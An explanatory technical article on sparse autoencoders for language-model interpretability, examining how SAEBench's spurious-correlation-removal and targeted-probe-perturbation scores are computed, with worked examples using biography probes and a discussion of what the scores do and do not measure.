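# How valid are the spurious-correlation-removal and targeted-probe-perturbation scores for sparse autoencoders?

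## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the idea of scoring by ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs to look for the concepts that a language model represents. They have proposed many competing designs since 2023, and they need a measure of quality to choose among them. Two such measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), record how the accuracy of simple classifiers changes when a handful of an SAE's units are switched off. Both belong to SAEBench, a collection of tests that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

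### From activation vectors to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer model in which this list had 512 entries. A single entry seldom has one meaning. One entry in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many entries. If so, each token's activation vector should be a sum of a few directions, because any one token involves only a few concepts. Sparse autoencoders are used to find those directions.

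It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_{enc}$, the offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$, and the directions $d_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent. Its strength on the token is $f_i(x)$, and its direction, or decoder vector, is $d_i$. Nobody labels the latents in advance. Training only pushes the autoencoder to reproduce its input with few latents active.

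Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the autoencoder has four latents, whose encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), with all offsets zero. For the input (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4, 5 and −3. ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so three latents are active, and their contributions add up to (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (3, 4) = (6, 8), twice the input. The third latent alone gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the input exactly.

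L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. If one token activates one latent and the next activates three, L0 over the pair is 2. Autoencoders for real language models usually have an L0 between 20 and 200, out of thousands of latents.

### Six ways of keeping latents quiet

The designs differ mainly in how they remove unwanted activity, such as the 3 and the 4 in the example. The ReLU autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of all latent strengths. The penalty also weakens the latents that should be active. With the encoder's weights held fixed, an offset of −4 on every latent turns 3, 4 and 5 into −1, 0 and 1, which turns off the two unwanted latents but also cuts the wanted one from 5 to 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with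 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this underestimation "shrinkage". In the paper's simplest case, one latent that should have strength 1 settles at 1/2.

The gated autoencoder splits the encoder into two paths, one that determines which latents fire and one that sets how strongly they fire. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer reduces activation strengths.

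*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 in the example would leave the 5 intact. Training directly penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed strength. The gated design is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder when its two paths share weights.

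In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. With *k* = 1, this gives exactly the right answer in the toy example.

A fixed *k* gives every token the same number of active latents, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* tokens. One BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

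Matryoshka autoencoders change the training objective and can use any of these activation rules. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train dictionaries that are nested like Russian dolls. The first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes the early latents to cover general concepts and leaves the specific ones to the later latents.

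### Why sparsity and reconstruction were not enough

The main argument for most of these designs was a curve showing reconstruction error at each level of L0. But an autoencoder can get the best possible score on this measure without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible vector.

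Bussmann and colleagues describe three milder versions of the same problem that occur in practice. In feature splitting, a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and no latent for punctuation in general remains. In feature absorption, a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" because a more specialised latent fires on it instead. In feature composition, latents for "red" and "triangle" merge into a single latent for red triangles. Each change reduces the number of active latents without hurting reconstruction, so the usual training objective favours it, even though the latents then reflect less accurately what the model represents.

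The direct way to evaluate an autoencoder would be to compare its latents with the language model's true features, but nobody knows what those features are. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. That left researchers with indirect evidence, such as whether the latents are useful for a task. SCR and TPP grew out of one such task, removing a bias from a classifier.

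### Probes and spurious cues

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activation vectors to detect one concept. It multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a cut-off. Because it is linear, a probe can only detect information that the model already represents roughly as a direction.

The standard example comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 web biographies covering 28 occupations, with a binary gender inferred for each subject from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation after removing the opening sentence that names it. In a nurse's biography, a mention of patient support is legitimate evidence. The word "she" is also statistical evidence, since most nurses are women, but it is a spurious cue because an occupation classifier should not use it. Deleting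 first names and gendered pronouns reduced the gaps between how often the classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation, but the remaining gaps still correlated with each occupation's gender imbalance. Many other words in a biography evidently carry information about gender, which is a reason to try removing that information inside the model instead.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) took the example to its extreme by using the same biographies to build a training set in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. Nothing in this set distinguishes "is a nurse" from "is a woman", so a probe trained on it (a biased probe) will typically use both. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, a probe that relied on gender alone would classify every male professor and female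 nurse correctly and everyone else incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 50 percent overall and zero for female professors and male nurses.

### From SHIFT to automated scores

The procedure that Marks and colleagues built for this situation is SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming. As Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) set it out in the conference version of the paper, it runs as follows:

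1. Find the latents that contribute most to the biased classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect each one, looking at the texts that activate it, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, now without those latents.

For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, step 1 produced 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. SHIFT does not need advance knowledge that gender is the problem, or biographies in which gender does not predict profession. Nearly all earlier methods needed labelled data of that kind.

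Ablating a latent means setting it to zero while leaving the others unchanged. Since the decoder only adds up contributions, ablating latent $i$ subtracts exactly $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the reconstruction. In the toy example, ablating the third latent subtracts (3, 4), so the input to a probe that reads the second entry falls from 4 to 0.

This suggests reversing the procedure and using the classifier to test the autoencoder. If a few latents represent gender and nothing else, ablating them should remove the gender bias without removing information about professions. If some latents represent "female nurse", ablating them will damage the information about both gender and profession. If gender is spread over hundreds of latents, ablating twenty will leave most of the gender information in place. SAEBench calls the two desirable properties completeness (a small set of latents captures the whole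 concept) and isolation (different concepts occupy different latents). It prefers ablation to steering, which pushes latents to new values, because steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept. Zeroing latents removes a concept only if those latents contain all of it.

SHIFT could not serve as a benchmark because a person had to read every autoencoder's latents. In November 2024, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) replaced this step with a formula that ranks latents by their effect on a probe. A language model can optionally check whether the top-ranked latents are interpretable. SCR then measures how much of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue is recovered after ablation. TPP extends the idea to datasets without a spurious cue by training one probe per class and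 checking whether ablating a class's latents harms that class's probe but not the others. Either score takes seconds to compute if the model's activations are already stored. Samuel Marks, who led the SHIFT paper, was one of the four co-authors.

Both scores became part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which was released in beta in December 2024. Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 with a paper, also titled *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The suite has eight metrics. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then predicts where it fires. Sparse probing and feature absorption test whether single latents match known concepts. The other four measure how well concepts are separated: SCR, TPP,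 an unlearning test, and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a thing, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without disturbing another, such as the language people speak there.

The suite came with more than 200 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, each with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They cover the six designs above and a seventh, P-annealing, which alters the training loss. The collection is large enough to rank designs, but the reliability of the rankings depends on how valid the scores are.

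### Four questions about a score

Evaluating the same autoencoder twice with different random seeds should give nearly the same score. Karvonen and colleagues list reproducibility among the requirements for their suite.

A score should also differ between autoencoders by more than its noise. Their ranking should stay the same when we change settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents to ablate.

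These two properties are not enough because, as Chanin observes, an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents could have both. A third question is therefore whether the score agrees with the autoencoder's known quality. That quality is not known for autoencoders trained on real language models, so the test requires synthetic data built from features the researcher has specified. A weaker check on real models is whether the score falls as training proceeds. If it does, it is probably responding to something other than quality.

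The last question, which goes back to SHIFT, is whether an autoencoder with a higher score does better at the practical task of removing a bias from a classifier without unbiased labels. A score could pass the other three tests and fail this one, for instance if its method for choosing latents depends on labels that a practitioner would not have.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues, who devised the scores, wrote in 2024 that they should serve only as additional evidence within a broader set of evaluations. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's evaluations in 2026 and concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate sparse autoencoders at all. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench and worked on its feature absorption metric. His audit excludes that metric on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general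 quality.

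## What the two scores compute

Karvonen et al. and Chanin disagree about how far to trust SCR and TPP, but they calculate the scores in the same way. A good ablation raises a probe's accuracy in SCR and lowers it in TPP.

### SCR, step by step

Take professors and nurses as the two professions and gender as the spurious cue. For this pair, SAEBench evaluates an autoencoder as follows:

1. Train the biased probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses only.
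2. Train another probe to predict gender, and use it to pick the *N* latents most closely tied to gender. An attribution score, which estimates how far each latent pushes that probe, does the ranking.
3. Pass the activation vectors of each test biography through the autoencoder and record the reconstruction error, which is the part of the vector that the reconstruction misses.
4. Set the chosen latents to zero, decode the rest, and add the recorded error back.
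5. Feed the result to the biased probe, without retraining it, and measure how often it gets the profession right on the balanced set.

The score is then

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on profession before the ablation and $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of an oracle probe, trained directly on profession with data in which gender does not predict it. A score of 0 means that the ablation left accuracy where it was, and a score of 1 means that the biased probe now does as well as the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation makes the probe worse, and nothing in the formula stops it from exceeding 1.

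For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, the best autoencoder in the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on profession from 0.72 to 0.91. If the oracle accuracy is 0.93, the figure that *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* gives for the original SHIFT experiment, the score is (0.91 − 0.72) / (0.93 − 0.72) = 0.19 / 0.21, or about 0.90.

The score depends on the denominator as much as on the gain. With an oracle at 0.95, the same ablation would score 0.83. For architects and journalists, accuracy on profession rose by 25 points, from 0.63 to 0.88. This gain is larger than the one for professors and nurses, but with the oracle again at 0.93, the score is lower, at 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83, compared with 0.90. When the biased probe starts close to the oracle, the denominator is small, so a shift of one or two points in accuracy changes the score a lot.

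SHIFT allowed the classifier to be retrained after the ablation, but SCR omits this step. In the original experiment, the biased probe was 63 percent accurate on unbiased data, and SHIFT with retraining raised this to 93 percent, matching the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues list 88 percent for ablation alone in the same setting, with ablations spread over the model's embedding and first five layers. Omitting retraining makes SCR a stricter test of the autoencoder, because a retrained probe could compensate for some of the damage that an imprecise ablation does to the information about profession. But it also means that SCR does not estimate the accuracy of the full SHIFT method.

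### What an ablation does to the probe's output

The whole intervention reduces to one subtraction. Write $e(x)$ for the reconstruction error, so that the autoencoder splits an activation vector exactly into

$$x = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

Ablating a set $S$ of latents subtracts their terms and leaves the error in place, so the vector that reaches the probe is

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

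A linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$ computes $w \cdot x + c$ and answers "yes" if the total is positive. On the ablated vector it computes

$$w \cdot x' + c = (w \cdot x + c) - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w)$$

Ablating a latent therefore lowers the probe's output by the latent's activation on the text times the dot product of its decoder vector with the probe's weights. This dot product is fixed for each latent and gives the size and direction of the change in the probe's output per unit of activation.

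Suppose a positive total means "nurse" and a negative total means "professor", and the biased probe wrongly gives a female professor's biography a total of +1.2. A latent for feminine pronouns has strength 4 on this text and a dot product of 0.5 with the probe's weights, so it contributes 2.0. Ablating it lowers the total to −0.8, and the probe then classifies the biography correctly. A male nurse's biography has a total of −0.5, of which a latent for masculine pronouns contributes 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. Ablating that latent raises the total to +0.7, which is also correct. For another male nurse, whose total starts at −1.5, the same ablation raises it only to −0.3. This is closer to the correct answer, but SCR doesn't register the improvement because it uses accuracy and the classification is still wrong.

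A probe takes one vector as input, but a biography has one for each token. If the input is the average of these vectors, as in SAEBench's sparse probing test, the formula still holds with each latent's average strength in place of $f_i(x)$, because averaging is also linear.

One of Chanin's control experiments fits this account. He shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder among its latents and left the encoder unchanged, so every latent still fired on the same texts with the same strength. SCR with ten latents ablated fell from 0.208 to −0.002. Sparse-probing accuracy, which depends only on how strongly the latents fire, barely changed.

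#### A linear readout, not the model's behaviour

SAEBench gives the ablated vector only to the probe. It computes the language model's activations once, stores them, and never runs the model on the altered vectors. This makes the evaluation fast. Karvonen and colleagues report about 6 minutes per autoencoder for SCR and 2 for TPP, against 45 for RAVEL, which puts its edited vectors back into the model and checks what the model then writes. Without that step, a high SCR score shows only that a certain linear function of one layer's activations has stopped depending on gender, not that the model's later layers would treat the text any differently.

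Some work that uses the scores describes them more broadly. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) call SCR and TPP "causal ablation" benchmarks and take them as evidence about the causal usefulness of features in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, a study of models trained on text written by their predecessors. "Causal" is accurate for the probe, since the ablation changes its output, but neither score measures an effect on the language model.

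The exact subtraction above holds only because SAEBench places the autoencoder and the probe at the same layer. In the original SHIFT experiments, Marks and colleagues ablated latents in several parts of Pythia-70M, starting with its embedding, and the changes passed through the layers in between before they reached the classifier.

SCR is also narrow because it measures the cue's removal only through one biased probe. If a latent's decoder vector is at right angles to the probe's weights, their dot product is zero and ablating the latent has no effect on the score, however much information about gender the latent carries. An ablation can therefore get a full score even when a freshly trained gender probe would still detect gender in the altered vectors.

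#### What the reconstruction error hides

Ablating latents does not change the error term. Even if an evaluator ablated every latent in the dictionary, the probe would still receive $b_{dec} + e(x)$, and any gender information in the error would still affect its output. In the female professor example, if the pronoun latent fires at half its proper strength because of the shrinkage that affects autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, it accounts for only 1.0 of the 2.0 that feminine pronouns contribute. The rest is in the reconstruction error, which step 4 adds back. The ablation therefore lowers the total only from +1.2 to +0.2, and the probe still outputs "nurse".

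Karvonen and colleagues add the error back so that any change in the probe's accuracy comes from the chosen latents and not from a large, destabilising gap between the vector and its reconstruction. This also makes autoencoders easier to compare, because with no latents ablated, $x'$ equals $x$ exactly and every autoencoder starts from the same $A_{\mathrm{base}}$. The 2024 paper instead describes applying the probe directly to the autoencoder's output, where a poor reconstruction could lower the probe's accuracy before any ablation.

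When the error is restored, poor reconstruction lowers an autoencoder's score only to the extent that its latents fail to capture information about the cue. Failing to capture information about profession doesn't lower the score, because the restored error still supplies that information to the probe. If an autoencoder's latents never fire, the ablation changes nothing and both scores are exactly zero.

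### Accuracy on the label and accuracy on the cue

The biased probe gives one answer per biography, which an evaluator can score against either profession or gender. The answer "nurse" is correct for nurses when scored against profession, but it counts as "female" and is correct for women when scored against gender. On a balanced set, each accuracy tightly constrains the other.

Half of the balanced set consists of biographies in which cue and label agree: male professors and female nurses. On these, an answer is right by both keys or wrong by both. The other half, female professors and male nurses, consists of conflicts, and there every answer is right by exactly one key. Let $a$ be the share of agreeing biographies that the probe gets right, and $q$ the share of conflicting ones in which its answer matches the profession. Then

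$$A_{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{a + q}{2}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{cue}} = \frac{a + (1 - q)}{2}$$

and adding the two gives

$$A_{\mathrm{label}} + A_{\mathrm{cue}} = \frac{1}{2} + a$$

Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, the sum cannot exceed 1.5. This is why Karvonen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a biased probe's mean accuracy over gender and profession is at most 75 percent. Subtracting the two accuracies gives $q - 1/2$, so a reader can recover both $a$ and $q$ from a pair of published accuracies.

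On Pythia-70M the professor/nurse probe had an accuracy of 0.77 on gender and 0.72 on profession. The sum is 1.49, so the probe got 99 percent of the agreeing biographies right, and $q$ is 0.72 − 0.77 + 0.5 = 0.45. After the ablation, accuracy on gender was 0.52 and accuracy on profession 0.91. The sum had slipped to 1.43, which puts $a$ at 0.93 and $q$ at 0.89. The same arithmetic works for the other three cases in the paper, assuming that both "after" figures in a row come from the same ablation:

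| Model and pair | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Agreeing biographies right (*a*) | Conflicts decided by profession (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.45 → 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.72 → 0.32 |
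| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.11 |

In every row, the probe starts out almost perfect on the agreeing biographies because it was trained only on those. Ablation mostly changes its accuracy on the conflicting ones. In the first row, the 19-point gain in profession accuracy is the average of a 44-point gain on female professors and male nurses and a 6-point loss on male professors and female nurses. SCR reflects only this average. It also pools female professors with male nurses, so it can hide a classifier that still fails on one of these groups, which worst-group accuracy would reveal.

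The identity also shows that an ablation cannot score well by making the probe useless. If the ablation reduced the probe to chance, $a$, $q$ and the probe's accuracy on profession would all be 0.5. For the first row, with the oracle at 0.93, the score would be (0.50 − 0.72) / 0.21, or about −1.05. Accuracy on profession rises only if the probe still has usable evidence about profession after the cue is removed.

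### Which concept the published score removes

The scores in the lower half of the table measure the removal of profession, which is the reverse of removing gender bias. On Pythia-70M, the biased probes had relied mostly on gender, and ablating gender latents improved their accuracy on profession. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the probes had mainly picked up profession. The probes' accuracy on profession was already 0.86 and 0.80, so removing gender could improve it only a little, and the score would hardly have distinguished one autoencoder from another. The researchers therefore ablated the latents for profession and measured the improvement on gender.

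In the professor/nurse case, the Gemma probe at first followed gender in 28 percent of the conflicting biographies. After the ablation that counts as a success, it followed gender in 68 percent. This is the opposite of debiasing, but it is still a legitimate test of whether an autoencoder keeps two concepts apart, because the formula does not depend on which concept is undesirable. An SCR of 0.4 on Pythia-70M and an SCR of 0.4 on Gemma-2-2B can therefore describe the removal of different concepts. Which concept is removed is not a fixed property of the language model either, because how far a probe leans towards one concept depends partly on the probe's training settings.

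The SAEBench paper does not settle the direction of its scores. Karvonen and colleagues name gender as the spurious correlation for the biographies and sentiment for a second dataset, of Amazon reviews. Elsewhere they write more loosely of removing one class, "e.g., gender", to improve accuracy on the other.

The published results are more informative. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* is a results page for one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, on the website that hosts SAEBench's scores. It lists SCR twice, as "Dir 1" and "Dir 2". Chanin evaluated what appears to be the same autoencoder five times and reported the averages of SAEBench's single headline score:

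| Latents ablated | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Mean of the two | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.215 |

The headline score is close to the direction 2 score and slightly above it. It is clearly not the direction 1 score or the average of the two. The labels do not show which concept each direction removes. Most plausibly, SAEBench uses, for each pair of classes, the direction in which the biased probe starts out less accurate and so has more room to improve. On Gemma-2-2B this would usually mean ablating profession and scoring gender, as in the 2024 paper. If SAEBench used the other direction for an occasional pair, that would explain why the headline score is slightly higher than the direction 2 score.

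If direction 1 is the removal of gender, its higher scores need not mean that gender is easier to remove. The Gemma probe for professors and nurses starts at 0.86 on profession and 0.64 on gender. Suppose the oracle reaches 0.95 on both. The gap to the oracle is then 9 points on profession and 31 on gender, so a gain of 2.7 points scores 0.30 on profession but 0.09 on gender.

For Gemma-2-2B, then, it is safer to read a headline SCR as the share of one concept's influence on a mixed probe that a few latents can remove while leaving another concept usable. Readers should not take it as the share of gender bias that an autoencoder can remove.

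### TPP, step by step

TPP needs only texts sorted into several classes, and SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories. For each dataset the procedure is:

1. For every class, train a probe to separate its texts from a random mix of the others. Call the accuracy of class *j*'s probe $A_j$.
2. For every class *i*, choose the *N* latents that contribute most towards a "yes" from its probe.
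3. Ablate class *i*'s latents, adding the reconstruction error back as in SCR, and measure the accuracy of every probe, not only the one for class *i*. Call the result for class *j*'s probe $A_{i,j}$.
4. Take the average accuracy that probes lose when their own class's latents go, and subtract the average accuracy that they lose when another class's latents go.

With losses counted as positive numbers, this is

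$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Here is an invented example with three professions. Each row gives the accuracy of all three probes after one ablation.

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Accountant latents | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
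| Attorney latents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Dentist latents | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The accountant probe loses 0.20 when its own latents are removed, the attorney probe 0.24 and the dentist probe 0.30, an average of 0.247. The six losses to other professions' probes are 0.04, 0.01, 0.04, 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01, an average of 0.017. TPP is the difference, 0.23. Most of the loss to other professions' probes is between accountants and attorneys, as one would expect if the autoencoder has some latents for office work or finance that serve both professions. This pattern is not visible in the average for the whole table.

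The published formulas differ from this one in two ways. The formula in the 2024 paper has maxima where those in the SAEBench paper and Karvonen and colleagues' announcement of the suite have means. Both versions also define each change as accuracy after ablation minus accuracy before, so every loss is negative. Taken literally, the formula with means gives −0.247 − (−0.017) = −0.23 for the table above, so a better autoencoder would have a lower score. The formula with maxima has a further problem, because the largest of several negative numbers is the smallest loss. It would subtract the 0.00 of a probe that lost nothing from the accountant probe's −0.20, giving −0.20. With losses counted as positive, the maxima are 0.30 and 0.04 and the score is 0.26.

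Published TPP scores are positive, so the evaluation evidently counts drops in accuracy as positive. Chanin also describes the score this way, as the drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the rest. The choice between maxima and means matters more in practice, because a maximum depends only on the most damaged probe, while a mean includes every class. TPP scores computed by the two rules are not comparable.

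TPP has no oracle and no normalisation, so it is measured in plain accuracy. If half the answers in a probe's test set are "yes" and half are "no", a probe that can no longer detect its class and always answers "no" is still right half the time. A probe that starts at 0.95 can therefore lose only about 0.45, and a TPP of 0.4 is close to the maximum. An SCR of 0.4 instead means that the ablation closed two fifths of the gap to the oracle's accuracy.

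The ablation is linear here too. When class *i*'s latents are ablated, the output of class *j*'s probe falls by the sum of each latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with class *j*'s weights. A benchmark of isolation can therefore penalize an autoencoder that has isolated a concept perfectly, because the probes are not independent of one another. The attorney probe was trained to separate attorneys from a mix that includes accountants, so evidence of accountancy may well lower its output. Suppose its output for an accountant's biography is −0.5, of which −0.9 comes from a latent that represents only accountancy. Ablating that latent raises the output to +0.4, and the probe now misclassifies the accountant as an attorney.

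### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues intend each score to measure both completeness and isolation. Completeness is how much of the targeted concept an ablation removes, and isolation is how much of everything else it leaves intact.

TPP measures completeness and isolation separately and combines them only in the last step. The average accuracy loss of the targeted probes, 0.247 in the example, reflects completeness, and that of the other probes, 0.017, reflects isolation. SCR combines the two from the start, because incomplete removal of gender and accidental removal of profession both lower the same accuracy.

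A middling score can therefore arise in opposite ways. Take the Pythia-70M probe for professors and nurses again, with a starting accuracy of 0.72 on profession and an assumed oracle of 0.93, and imagine two autoencoders that both score 0.5:

| | Agreeing biographies right (*a*) | Conflicts decided by profession (*q*) | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
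| Before ablation | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Autoencoder that spreads gender over many latents | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.825 | 0.655 | 0.5 |
| Autoencoder whose gender latents also carry profession | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Completeness fails where gender is spread over many latents and the ablation has removed only some of them. The probe is still almost perfect on male professors and female nurses, and it still follows gender in a third of the conflicts. Isolation fails where the gender latents also carry profession. The ablation has removed gender entirely, so the probe is exactly as accurate on the conflicts as on the agreeing biographies, and its answers match the person's gender half the time, which is chance. But the ablation has also removed some of the evidence about profession, and the probe now makes mistakes on easy cases that it used to get right.

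Ablating more latents would probably help where gender is spread across many of them, but would do nothing for an autoencoder that has already lost information about profession. Accuracy on gender after the ablation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.655 in the first and 0.50 in the second. The evaluator can compute it from the same probe outputs, but the SCR formula does not use it.

TPP can hide the same difference because it subtracts one loss from the other. Losses of 0.16 for the targeted probes and 0.01 for the others give a score of 0.15, as do losses of 0.35 and 0.20. In the first case, the autoencoder's latents barely affect other classes but cover little of each class. In the second, they cover most of each class but also do heavy damage to neighbouring classes.

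## Which latents are ablated, and how many

Both scores depend on which latents the evaluator ablates (sets to zero) and how many. The evaluator uses a formula to choose *N* latents, at most 500 of the autoencoder's thousands. A low score therefore does not always mean that the autoencoder has failed to separate concepts. The formula may have missed the relevant latents, or *N* may have been a poor choice for that autoencoder.

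### The attribution score

SAEBench ranks latents by an attribution score, which it calculates separately for each probe. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues define the score of latent *i* as

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where $P$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. The other two terms are the latent's mean activation on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it. The dot product gives the change in the probe's output per unit of activation, and the difference in means gives how much more strongly the latent fires on one group of texts than on the other. A latent that fires equally on both groups scores zero however strongly it affects the probe. This keeps out latents that are active on almost every text.

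Because the decoder and the probe are both linear, the score has an exact meaning. Take the probe's average output on texts with the concept and subtract its average output on texts without it. The offsets cancel, and this gap splits into one term per latent plus a term for the reconstruction error:

$$P \cdot (\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}) = \sum_i I_i + P \cdot (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-})$$

Ablating latent *i* therefore narrows the gap by exactly $I_i$. The formula is a special case of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an internal value by multiplying the change by the gradient of the output. Marks and colleagues used a more compute-intensive version that takes the gradient at ten points along the change, because the simple estimate was inaccurate in the language model's earliest layers. In SAEBench, where the autoencoder and the probe share a layer, the simple estimate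 is exact for the average output. It is still only a guide to accuracy, because accuracy depends on how many individual texts cross the probe's cut-off.

Here are four invented latents, scored against a probe that answers "yes" for women:

| What the latent responds to | Mean activation, women | Mean activation, men | Difference | Dot product with probe | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
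| Feminine pronouns | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| Masculine pronouns | 0.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 | −0.40 | 1.20 |
| Charity work | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Quoted speech | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

The latent for charity work has by far the largest difference in activation. But its direction is almost at right angles to the probe's weights, so it contributes only 0.12 of a total gap of 2.67, and ablating it would change very little. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) similarly argues that the texts that activate a latent do not fully describe its effect on a language model's output.

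#### Absolute and signed rankings

The latent for masculine pronouns has a positive score because both of its factors are negative. It is more active in men's biographies and pushes the probe's output towards "man", which helps the probe separate the two groups. A latent has a negative score if it makes the groups harder to separate. For example, the latent for quoted speech is more active in women's biographies but pushes the output towards "man".

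SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of the score and TPP ranks them by the signed value, which suits their different aims. SCR is meant to make a classifier's output independent of gender, so an influence in either direction matters. If these four latents supplied the whole gap, ablating the top three by absolute value would leave a gap of only 0.12. The signed ranking would choose charity work instead of quoted speech and leave a gap of −0.60, so the probe would lean in the opposite direction on average. TPP is meant to damage the targeted probe, and ablating a latent that works against the probe would improve the probe.

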